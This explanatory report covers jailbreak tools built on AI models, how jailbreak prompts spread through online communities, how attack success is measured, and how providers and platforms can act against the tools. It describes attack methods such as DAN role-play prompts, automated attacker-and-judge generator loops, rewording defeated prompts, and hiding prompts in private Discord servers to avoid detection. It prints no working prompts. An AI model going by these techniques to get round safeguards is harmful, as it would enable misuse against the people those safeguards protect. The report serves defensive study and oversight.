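# Derivative jailbreak tools built on AI models and how platform operators can control them

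## What is a derivative jailbreak tool, and who can act against it?

A derivative jailbreak tool is a product, built on or around an AI model, that supplies, writes or applies jailbreaks for its user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some of these tools are web pages of copied text, and others are software with paying subscribers. Who can act against a tool depends mostly on where the model it uses runs and whose account the requests come from.

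A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a program that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Most people use one by typing into a chat window, but software uses an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. A company that wants a travel assistant, for example, usually rents a model through an API rather than training its own. It then puts a system prompt in front of every conversation, which is a set of standing instructions, usually invisible to the user, on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of criminal services that run on language models, calls this "pre-train and prompt". The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. Prompting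 costs little and needs no training data, and it was the main method among the criminal services too.

### The safeguards a jailbreak has to get past

The model provider, the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it, can act at several points. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It adds safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. It also decides who can use which model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has heavy safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Finally, the provider reviews past use for patterns of abuse and acts against the accounts responsible.

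Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the usual name, "defense in depth", for combining safeguards so that an attacker has to beat several imperfect layers. OpenAI layers its safeguards in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models in that family also run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer and can stop an unsafe one partway through.

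Jailbreaks vary in severity. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, so it aims to make the serious kinds rare and hard to find.

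### From a prompt to a tool

A jailbreak prompt becomes a tool when somebody packages it so that other people can use it without understanding it. A draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has four axes: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. Putting a known prompt behind a button does little to change the first two. It can make the jailbreak much easier to obtain and turn into a working attack, so that people without a specialist's skill or patience can use it through a link.

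The simplest such product is the prompt collection, which is a list, document or code repository of jailbreak texts that users copy into an ordinary chat. It contains no model and sends no requests.

A custom chatbot can spare users from copying a jailbreak prompt, because its hidden instructions already contain the jailbreak and the user types only the request. On a host platform, a service where users publish chatbots that run on a provider's model, a builder chooses a model, writes instructions for it and shares the result. FlowGPT and Quora's Poe are two such platforms. OpenAI's version is the custom GPT, which can hold instructions, reference files and connections to outside services, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026.

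A generator uses one model to attack another. The attacking model writes an attempt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model uses that score to write another attempt. The user doesn't need a stock of prompts because the program keeps producing new ones.

A wrapper is software that places its own interface and hidden instructions between the user and someone else's model. A browser client works inside the web browser, often as an extension that changes what the user sends to a chatbot's normal web page. Users may not be able to tell from a wrapper's name which model, called the backend model, produces the answers. Lin and colleagues traced BadGPT and XXXGPT, two products on sale in 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

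The last kind is the altered open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, and some people change them until the model seldom refuses, then publish the result as an "uncensored" model. Using such a model is not strictly jailbreaking, because little is left to bypass, but the user gets the same answers. The kinds can also be combined, as when a wrapper runs on an altered model. Lin and colleagues found both jailbroken commercial models and uncensored ones behind the services they examined.

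### Who can see the use, and who can stop it

The model provider has the most ways to act against a jailbreak tool, but users often reach its models through other companies. Cloud resellers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry offer providers' models to their own customers. Aggregators pass requests to many providers' models through one account. Either can cut off a customer whom the provider may be unable to identify from the traffic it sees.

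That stream is difficult to police because providers ordinarily enforce their rules against the paying organisation. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. It sends errors and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold, and withdraws access if the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days. To block a single end user, OpenAI needs the builder to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each person that need not reveal a name. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them. Aggregators can also pass them along, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its customers can do so for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This system works well for an honest business with one bad customer. The maker of a jailbreak tool, however, has no such interest in helping the provider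 identify its users, so the provider does better to act against the maker's own account.

Other parties control distribution but don't handle the requests. A browser-extension store can remove a browser client. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced that Google's store now explicitly disallows extensions designed to circumvent the safety guardrails of AI services, with enforcement from August 1, 2026. A code host such as GitHub can take down a repository, and a forum's moderators can delete a thread, but neither learns what people do with copies they have already made. A court is slower, but it can order a named person to stop or a company to hand over its records, which no platform can do to outsiders.

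| Kind of tool | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt collection | The provider of whichever model the user pastes a prompt into. The forum or code host sees the text, not its use. | The provider can block the technique or close the user's account. The forum or code host can remove the page, but not the copies. |
| Custom chatbot | The host platform and the model provider; on some platforms the builder too. | The host platform can remove the chatbot. The provider can block requests or put pressure on the platform. |
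| Generator | The target model's provider sees the attempts. The attacking model's provider sees them being written, if that model is a rented one. | Either provider can close the account. A code host can remove the program. Nobody can interrupt it when both models run on the user's own machine. |
| Wrapper or browser client | The backend provider, plus any reseller or aggregator in between. The maker, if requests pass through the maker's server. | The provider, reseller or aggregator can close the account in use. An extension store can remove the client. A court can act against a maker it can identify. |
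| Altered open-weight model | The person running it; perhaps a hosting company, if it runs on rented machines. | A site that offers the download can remove it, and a hosting company can end its service. Nobody can recall the copies. |

The last row shows a limit on every operator's control, because the original provider takes no part in the use. In the other rows, somebody can usually act but may not. For example, Lin and colleagues found a criminal service demonstrating a sample chatbot on Poe. Poe's rules prohibited illegal activities at the time, but the chatbot stayed up throughout the observation period, from July 2023 to March 2024.

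### One request through a custom chatbot

Suppose someone publishes a chatbot on Poe with a jailbreak in its hidden instructions, and a stranger asks it for a phishing email. Poe offers two ways to build such a chatbot, and they differ in what each party can see.

In the simpler one, the prompt bot, the builder writes only a prompt, which Poe passes to the underlying model as a system message, according to Poe's *Text generation*. The host platform is in the best position to act because it holds the builder's instructions, the user's request and the answer, and can link the request to an account. Under Quora's *Poe Privacy Policy*, the company collects email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The model provider receives the hidden instructions and the request together, so it can run its classifiers on them, but Poe generally does not share usernames or email addresses with providers.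 The provider can therefore refuse to write the phishing email but cannot, on its own, ban the person who asked for it. It is less clear what the builder can see. The policy allows outside developers to receive details of interactions, including chat contents, but the developers it expressly permits to view and store chats are those who build through an API.

Those developers use the second method, in which the chatbot runs on the builder's own server. Poe sends the user's message to that server and relays the reply. The builder sees the conversation, though generally not the user's name. Poe sees the message and the reply, but may not see the instructions the server adds or which model it calls. If the server calls a commercial model through the builder's own API account, that model's provider sees the complete request coming from the builder and may have no sign that Poe was involved.

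OpenAI both hosts custom GPTs and provides the model behind them, so it holds the account, the instructions and the conversation. Builders cannot read individual conversations, but any outside service connected to the GPT may receive relevant parts of what the user types.

### The same software in permitted hands

An operator can't infer a user's intent from any of this. Red-teamers, who attack a system with permission in order to find and fix its weaknesses, use the same kinds of software as abusers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to keep discovering new attack strategies against its other models, which makes GPT-Red a generator. Anthropic invites outsiders to submit potential cyber jailbreaks through a programme on HackerOne, a security-reporting site.

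Writing about high-risk security work in general, such as developing exploits, Anthropic attributes the difference to context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The same test fits jailbreak tools, but it is hard to apply from a distance because the code doesn't show whether the work is authorized. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company settles this in advance for cybersecurity, by reviewing applicants for its more capable security models and tying each approval to a particular person or service, project and model. An extension store doesn't know its users this well, so Chrome's rule depends on what an extension is designed to do. Walton's announcement makes no exception for testers. That is easier to enforce, but it also shuts out some legitimate tools.

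### Attack success rate

Research on jailbreaks usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer, as judged by a stated rule. Two such rates often measure different things, so a rate of 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one of 0.3. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, because researchers often count a forbidden request as a success if any attempt gets through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. One earlier paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model, but it used the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method and only one answer for the rival. Chouldechova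 and colleagues tried plain requests with no jailbreak on a version of Meta's Llama 2. Drawing 50 answers to each request, they reached a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods tested on that model in an earlier survey. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but repeated attempts alone seem to account for most of the best method's success rate.

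The judge is a second source of trouble, since it is commonly another AI model and makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Suppose jailbreak attempts succeed half the time on each of two models. On the first, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, but the measured success rates would be about 46% and 60%, so the first model would look safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

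The survey with the 17 methods used 160 supposedly forbidden questions, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten questions on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that answers the other nine may raise the attack success rate without breaking that policy.

Studies also differ in how much of the system they attack. OpenAI runs the jailbreak evaluation in its GPT-5.6 system card on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in production. The scores therefore measure only the model's own resistance, and a ChatGPT user would also have to get past the other safeguards.

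## How do jailbreak prompts spread through online communities?

Jailbreak prompts spread mainly because people post them publicly and others copy, test and rework them. Users began jailbreaking ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*. Within a month, one user had posted a jailbreak on Reddit. It was a very long request in ordinary English that anyone could give to the chatbot. Reddit, which consists of user-run forums called subreddits, was one early centre for jailbreaks. The other was Discord, where people use invite links to join chat groups called servers.

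Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tracked the first year of this sharing. They collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023, and 1,405 of them (9.3%) were jailbreaks. The models they tested are long out of date, so the success rates they measured are a poor guide to today's products, but their record of who shared prompts, and where, is still useful.

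### Who shared prompts in the first year

The 14 sources were three subreddits about ChatGPT, six Discord servers with channels for prompts, three prompt websites and two public datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mostly by the labels users had given them. On FlowGPT, for example, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if users had tagged it as one. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, they treated every post as a candidate.

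This method misses jailbreaks that nobody labelled and any in private groups the researchers didn't join. It can also count prompts that never worked. As a check, three people separately labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). This suggests that people can apply the definition consistently, but it doesn't measure how many tags were wrong.

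Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (78.7%) did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that amateurs did most of the sharing. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active posted 36 in three Discord servers over 250 days, and its owner quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Together the 28 accounts posted roughly 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the total, so removing them would have left most of the supply in place. The people behind these accounts may have posted more, however, because one person can hold several accounts.

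The paper also describes 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. Each cluster is roughly one prompt and its variants. To find them, the researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters.

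About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. The typical small cluster came from two accounts, appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 large clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The earliest and most widespread of them grew from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that tells the chatbot to play a character who isn't bound by its usual rules.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the large clusters may have grown because their prompts worked, but their own tests only weakly support this. On GPT-3.5, 129 prompts sampled from the small clusters had an average attack success rate of 0.644, compared with 0.685 for prompts from the large clusters, and 16 of the 129 scored above 0.95. An operator that tracks only the famous jailbreaks will therefore miss obscure ones that work just as well.

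### From Reddit and Discord to prompt websites

A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites last, after an average of 23 days. The first DAN prompt in the data appeared on the subreddit r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on January 8, 2023, and variants began appearing on other subreddits and Discord about a month later.

Prompts that started on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One large cluster, labeled "Anarchy" in the paper, took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users explicitly asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. A model provider that watched only public pages could therefore have learned of these prompts more than three months after people started using them.

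Most sharing then moved from Reddit and Discord to websites. Up to August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. FlowGPT accounted for 405 jailbreaks over the whole period, more than any other source, and two of the 11 large clusters appeared nowhere else. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to users who had begun to package a prompt with a model and release the two as a service, which the forums helped to promote. Custom chatbots are a more developed form of these services.

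The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The researchers chose their six Discord servers before they began collecting, and three of the six yielded no prompts after September 2023. Members who had moved to a newer server would appear to have stopped sharing. The Reddit collection also ended a month before the study period did. However, one of the three websites, JailbreakChat, where users voted on how well prompts worked, had stopped updating after May, which would have lowered the count for websites.

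### What OpenAI's November 2023 update changed

To test how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large clusters. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, which GPT-4 had written and people had checked, and submitted each combination to the model five times. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question rather than refusing or evading it. Five prompts had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

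The researchers then repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success rate with no jailbreak | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

The June update made almost no difference. In November, 39 of the 55 prompts fell below 0.1. The new version also refused harmless questions that came with one of the defeated prompts, even a request to add 1 and 1. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text rather than the question.

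Automatically rewording the jailbreak prompts weakened the model's defenses. The average success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the method, and the best rate rose from 0.477 to as much as 0.857. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to improve on the original. Three prompts from the small clusters had success rates above 0.8 on the November version without any changes.

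The first column of the table shows that GPT-3.5 answered about 42% of the questions with no jailbreak at all. Many of them weren't forbidden in practice. The March version answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. After the November update, even the reworded prompts did slightly worse on average than asking the questions without a jailbreak. The update was therefore a bigger setback for users with ordinary jailbreak prompts than the rewording test suggests, but a much smaller one for anyone who could find or make one of the best prompts.

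Separate filters reduced jailbreak success less than the update did. Shen and colleagues added three filters to GPT-3.5, one at a time. OpenAI's moderation service cut the jailbreaks' average success rate by 0.091, while filters from Together and Nvidia cut it by 0.030 and 0.019. OpenAI's service cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 0.431.

### Can people without expertise write a jailbreak?

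People who can write their own jailbreaks have less need of forums. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary users could write them. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, through social media and word of mouth. Participants rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers classed the 46 who gave themselves 5 or less as novices and the 46 who gave themselves 6 or more as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

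The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card. Human annotators scored the answers from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed response).

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing in the forbidden request unchanged, which never worked, and 21 then made small changes, which also failed. Some of them later improved. Without having seen any examples, novices came up with several strategies already common on forums, and their prompts were more varied than those of the experts, 41 of whom imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. Some novices also presented the request as a way of protecting people, an approach missing from the researchers' catalogue of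 known types. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

Experts still reached the higher scores more often and tended to succeed several times in different ways, whereas some novices never got past a refusal. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116), although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeed whatever their expertise, but their results support the narrower claim that people without expertise could succeed but were less likely to.

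The choice of task probably also made the participants look more skilled. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues tried 448 jailbreaks from forums and other online sources on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Misinformation, the category that includes fake news, was the easiest to obtain. Depending on the type of jailbreak, the models failed to refuse between 31% and 40% of the time, compared with 4% to 16% for sexually explicit content. The sample of participants was also limited. Nearly two thirds were aged 18 to 25, few claimed advanced knowledge, and they rated their own expertise.

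In the same test, each type of jailbreak avoided a refusal only 20% to 29% of the time across all subjects, even though the researchers had left out prompts with negative votes. They called only four of the 448 prompts universal, meaning that they worked well enough across all three models and every kind of question. These success rates are much lower than those in *Do Anything Now*, partly because that study drew its prompts from the most popular clusters and included many questions that a model would answer anyway. A newcomer to a forum in 2023 could find plenty of prompts but still had to find out which ones worked. The comments helped because they often discussed this.

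### Reddit's ban and where members went

In 2023 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). The site reported on December 18 that Reddit had banned the subreddit that morning. Most members probably read jailbreaks without sharing any. In the 2023 data, only 183 accounts had shared a jailbreak there, just over 1% of members at the time.

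The reason for the ban is not entirely clear. Reddit's notice cited Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of the site. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* also cites this "don't break the site" rule, but describes a different kind of conduct. Under a post about Google's Gemini, one member uploaded a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version of her in a bikini, and another member supplied it. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED asked about the posts. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media, including this behaviour.

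The rule Reddit cited when it banned the subreddit is not its rule on intimate media, so the images may not have been the reason for the ban. In *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a blog post against the decision, RoboRhythms complains that the rule doesn't clearly match what members were doing. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that jailbreak prompts might disturb Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies, but offers no evidence for it. Eight U.S. senators, whose source for the case was WIRED, wrote only that the community "was later removed for policy violations" in their *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026). The letter asked Reddit and five other companies to explain their rules on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and how they enforce them.

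Other platforms tightened their rules at about the same time. X, the social network that hosts the chatbot Grok, changed its terms from January 15, 2026 to forbid jailbreaking and related techniques meant to override safety controls. Users who break this rule can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb's report says that GitHub was also removing repositories, though it names none, and that the changes look coordinated. It gives no evidence that the companies consulted one another. The measures also differed, since Reddit closed a community that discussed jailbreaks of other companies' models, while X mainly acted to protect its own.

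Displaced members moved to Discord, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can take a page down. PiunikaWeb gives no numbers for either group, so their current size is uncertain. It also reports no action by Discord comparable to Reddit's.

RoboRhythms argues that the ban made jailbreaking harder to observe without reducing it. Evidence from 2023 supports the first claim, since prompts from Discord took months to surface and some users kept them there on purpose. The second claim is less convincing because closing a subreddit with 229,000 members makes casual discovery harder. Many people who see jailbreaks on a subreddit that size would never look for an invitation to a private server. The ban probably made jailbreaking a little harder for beginners and monitoring a little harder for providers, with little effect on the most committed members.

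### Why people take part

The evidence on motives is indirect, drawn from what people posted and what others wrote about them, because neither study asked forum members for their reasons. Participants in *Don't Listen To Me* received a task and a gift card, so their behaviour shows their ability but not their motives.

Curiosity and amusement were early motives. According to PiunikaWeb, jailbreaking in 2022 was mostly about making ChatGPT tell a joke it shouldn't. RoboRhythms writes that many members of the banned subreddit were testing limits and trying to understand how the models reason. RoboRhythms is sympathetic to them, but the large number of accounts that shared only one jailbreak fits a passing interest. Those accounts could also belong to people who wanted one particular thing and got it.

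Some people seem to want recognition. Commenters judged new prompts, JailbreakChat's users voted on them, and a few jailbreakers have become known by name, including Pliny the Liberator, who drew attention to the change in X's terms. Recognition might also explain why one Discord user kept improving and sharing prompts for 250 days, but this is a guess.

Others object to the restrictions themselves. RoboRhythms writes on behalf of people who feel "locked out of meaningful control over the tools they pay for", and complains that AI companies promise more freedom, such as modes for adult content, and then don't deliver it. On this view, a jailbreak corrects an overcautious product. The argument is strongest when a model refuses a harmless request, and it barely applies to requests that would injure someone else.

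Sexual content is the best documented motive. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper that followed up WIRED's report, described a hub where users exchanged prompts for getting Gemini to alter the clothing in photographs. In January 2026, the blog Pixel Envy, in *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, pointed readers to an investigation of a Telegram group by the news site 404 Media. The interest goes back at least to 2023. When Shen and colleagues combined a request for campaign emails with a jailbreak found only on FlowGPT, GPT-3.5 declined, saying its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires, so the jailbreak had evidently been written for a different use. Erotic fiction and fake images of real women can both require a jailbreak, but only the images have a victim who did not consent.

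Most of the evidence for crime comes from outside the forums. Some of the criminal services that Lin and colleagues examined ran on jailbroken commercial models. Yu and colleagues based their fake-news task on what they describe as the first known arrest for misusing ChatGPT. Neither example shows how many forum members are criminals, but that number may not matter much, because a fraudster can copy a public prompt without joining the discussion.

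### Who learns of a new jailbreak first

Some jailbreakers keep a new technique quiet so that it goes on working, which is why people on Discord asked others not to repost. Security researchers also keep quiet, but they tell the company first so that it can fix the weakness before others exploit it. Anthropic's HackerOne programme serves this purpose.

Academic researchers sometimes report jailbreaks to the companies and platforms concerned and also publish them. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time Shen and colleagues submitted their paper, LMSYS had acknowledged the report and FlowGPT's security team was investigating. They also published the jailbreaks they had collected. Most were already easy to find, but some came from invitation-only Discord servers. Publication gave defenders a common set of prompts to test against,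 but also made those prompts available to everyone else.

In July 2026 a prominent jailbreaker said he was withholding a universal technique to allow time for disclosure. This is much closer to the custom of security researchers than to that of the Discord users, and such a delay is most useful when the technique is universal. While the technique stays private, outsiders have to rely on the jailbreaker's word or on confirmation from the provider.

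Disclosure can also have consequences that the person reporting a jailbreak doesn't control. In June 2026, the White House had a report on a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, to appraise it. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes an assessment that the prompts worked because they asked for defensive work. According to that assessment, Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Willison feared that officials without technical knowledge were ready to ban any model that could help secure code. A jailbreaker who expects a report to lead to a ban rather than a better safeguard has less reason to submit it.

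## How does a shared prompt become an automated generator?

A shared prompt often stops working when the provider changes its model, and most people who copied it can't repair it. Shen and colleagues revived some of the jailbreaks defeated by OpenAI's November 2023 update by rewording them automatically. A generator builds this kind of repair into a product, so the user supplies only the forbidden request.

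### What the loop adds

In a generator's loop, an attacker model proposes attempts, the target answers them, and a judge's scores guide the next attempts. Capable models can now act as the attacker with little human help.

Automation helps partly because a program can keep trying prompts unattended. Feedback adds to this because the program can build on the attempts that scored best instead of starting over each time.

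Automation also makes unreliable jailbreaks more useful. The usual attack success rate counts a jailbreak as successful if one attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that requires every one of a set number of attempts to work. A prompt that works 80% of the time will work five times in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Someone who copies a prompt from a forum may give up after a failure or two, but a generator can retry in the background, so its user may never notice the failures.

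The judge in an automated loop is a weak point because it can count many failed attempts as working jailbreaks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with automated loops, then had a stricter panel of judges review the apparent successes. The panel confirmed 93.8% of them in one set of runs but only 15.5% in another.

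### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.002, or one in 500, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Few people would type 500 attempts by hand, but a program can easily send that many.

Now suppose the operator flags every failure and closes an account after ten flags. The chance of a success before the account closes is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, so an attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. Half of all attackers would succeed within 35 accounts, but about one in seven would still not have succeeded after 100.

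An attacker still needs an average of 500 tries to find a jailbreak, but closing accounts forces them to get a new account after every ten attempts. The benefit depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Getting 50 accounts takes about eight hours at ten minutes each, or about seven weeks if an identity check stretches each replacement to a day.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns the same reasoning into a procedure for a hypothetical developer. One red team looks for jailbreaks while the developer leaves the team's accounts open. Whenever the developer would have banned a team member, it tells them and adds time to their total. A separate red team tries to get past the identity checks to determine how much time to add.

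The developer then compares how long misuse takes with and without safeguards. If a person can make Q useful requests per day on an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take

r/Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Experts estimate how long would-be attackers are willing to persist, and the developer uses that to work out how much harm the extra time prevents. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say it is hard to apply where a few answers are enough to cause significant harm.

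### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 50 accounts depends heavily on how many failures the operator flags. If it flags only half, an account lasts about 20 attempts and has a 4% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 26 accounts. If it flags one in ten, the attacker needs fewer than six.

The attempts are rarely independent either. A generator can use results from a closed account to guide its attempts on the next one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. But if the operator uses the failed attempts to improve its classifiers, the chance of success may fall instead.

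Forbidden requests also differ in how easy they are to unblock. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own probability of success. They describe the spread of these probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then approximately

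1 − C × N^(−α)

when N is large, where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The easy requests succeed early, and those left over are mostly hard, so progress slows down. Suppose the average chance of success is again 0.002 and α is 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. After 500 attempts, about 39% of requests would have succeeded at least once, compared with 63% if all requests were equally easy. After 5,000 attempts the figures would be about 73% and more than 99.99%.

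The variation between requests makes small tests misleading. Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on two models, using 159 harmful requests and two judges. They used the results of 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. A simple calculation, which assumes that any request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed, was off by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the beta method. The ranking of attacks can also change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. Both target models are now old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products, but an operator can use the same method to estimate how often a persistent generator would succeed.

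The account arithmetic also assumes that every attacker starts from nothing. A tool maker who uses up 50 accounts to find a reliable jailbreak can give it to every customer, so the number of accounts used up per customer may be tiny. For this reason, the red team in Clymer and colleagues' procedure keeps looking for jailbreaks on social media and black markets after the model's release. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards. The delay exists because the attackers still have a lot of work to do, and it would disappear if the harm needed only one answer from the model.

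### Automated attacks on three Anthropic models

Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. The study tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, or "intents", in ten categories ranging from privacy to child safety. Uncensored open-weight models wrote the attacks. A judge model flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models, each from a different company, reviewed them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful.

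Two kinds of attack covered the full list against all three targets, for a total of 15,652 attempts per target. The first, an adaptive search, used the target's answers to improve later attempts. The second rewrote the request persuasively, without any feedback.

| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
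| Both kinds together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewrite, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst, so an operator can't assume that an update is as resistant as the version it replaces. The last two rows leave out attempts that drew an empty reply. Opus 4.8 answered 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76% and Fable 5 only 56%. When Fable 5 answered, adaptive search succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8, so much of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from not replying. Empty replies still protect the public, since a jailbreak tool gains nothing from them, but they may also mean more refusals of harmless requests. Against persuasive rewrites, Fable 5 remained far more resistant even when it answered.

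Fixed disguises, such as a role-play in the style of the 2023 DAN prompts, don't adapt to the target and almost never worked. In 46,956 attempts on each model, they produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 17 of Fable 5. Franco didn't try them on Fable 5.1. Copying an old template therefore seems a poor way to attack these models, and a tool that writes new attempts has a clear advantage.

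Across all the attacks, including some that not every model faced, the panel confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Each model had failures in every category, but their weak points differed. In the two attacks that all three faced, cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the weakest on criminal and economic requests, at 13.52%.

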